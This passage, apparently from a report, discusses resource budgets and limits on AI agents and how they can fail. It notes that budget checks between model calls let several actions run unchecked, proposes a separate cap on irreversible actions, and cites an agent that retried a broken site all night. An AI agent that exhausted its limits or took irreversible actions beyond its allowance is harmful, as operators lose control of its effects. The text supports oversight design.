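A search found no investigated incident in which one of these budgets stopped a deployed AI agent halfway and left a system damaged, or clearly contained an attack. Such incidents may well exist unpublished, since companies have little reason to report them. A practice exam problem from Barking Iguana, which is not a documented incident, describes an agent that kept retrying a broken supplier website all night and produced an empty table.

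Another blog post, tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, also names no incident, but its argument doesn't depend on one. Many systems check the budget only between calls to the model, so if one reply requests three actions, all three may run before the next check. Because cost is a poor measure of harm, the post proposes a separate allowance for irreversible actions. That would bring a budget closer to the limit on effects that the theory requires, although someone would still have to judge which actions qualify.

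The Redshift clusters are the closest documented parallel. Nobody had limited the number of repairs, but the automated system ran out of something it needed partway through and left the clusters worse off than before it started. To learn how often this happens to AI agents, a provider would have to count the runs that end at a limit, check how many leave unfinished changes, and record whether a later run or a person completes the repair. Counting only customer complaints would leave out the agents that recovered.
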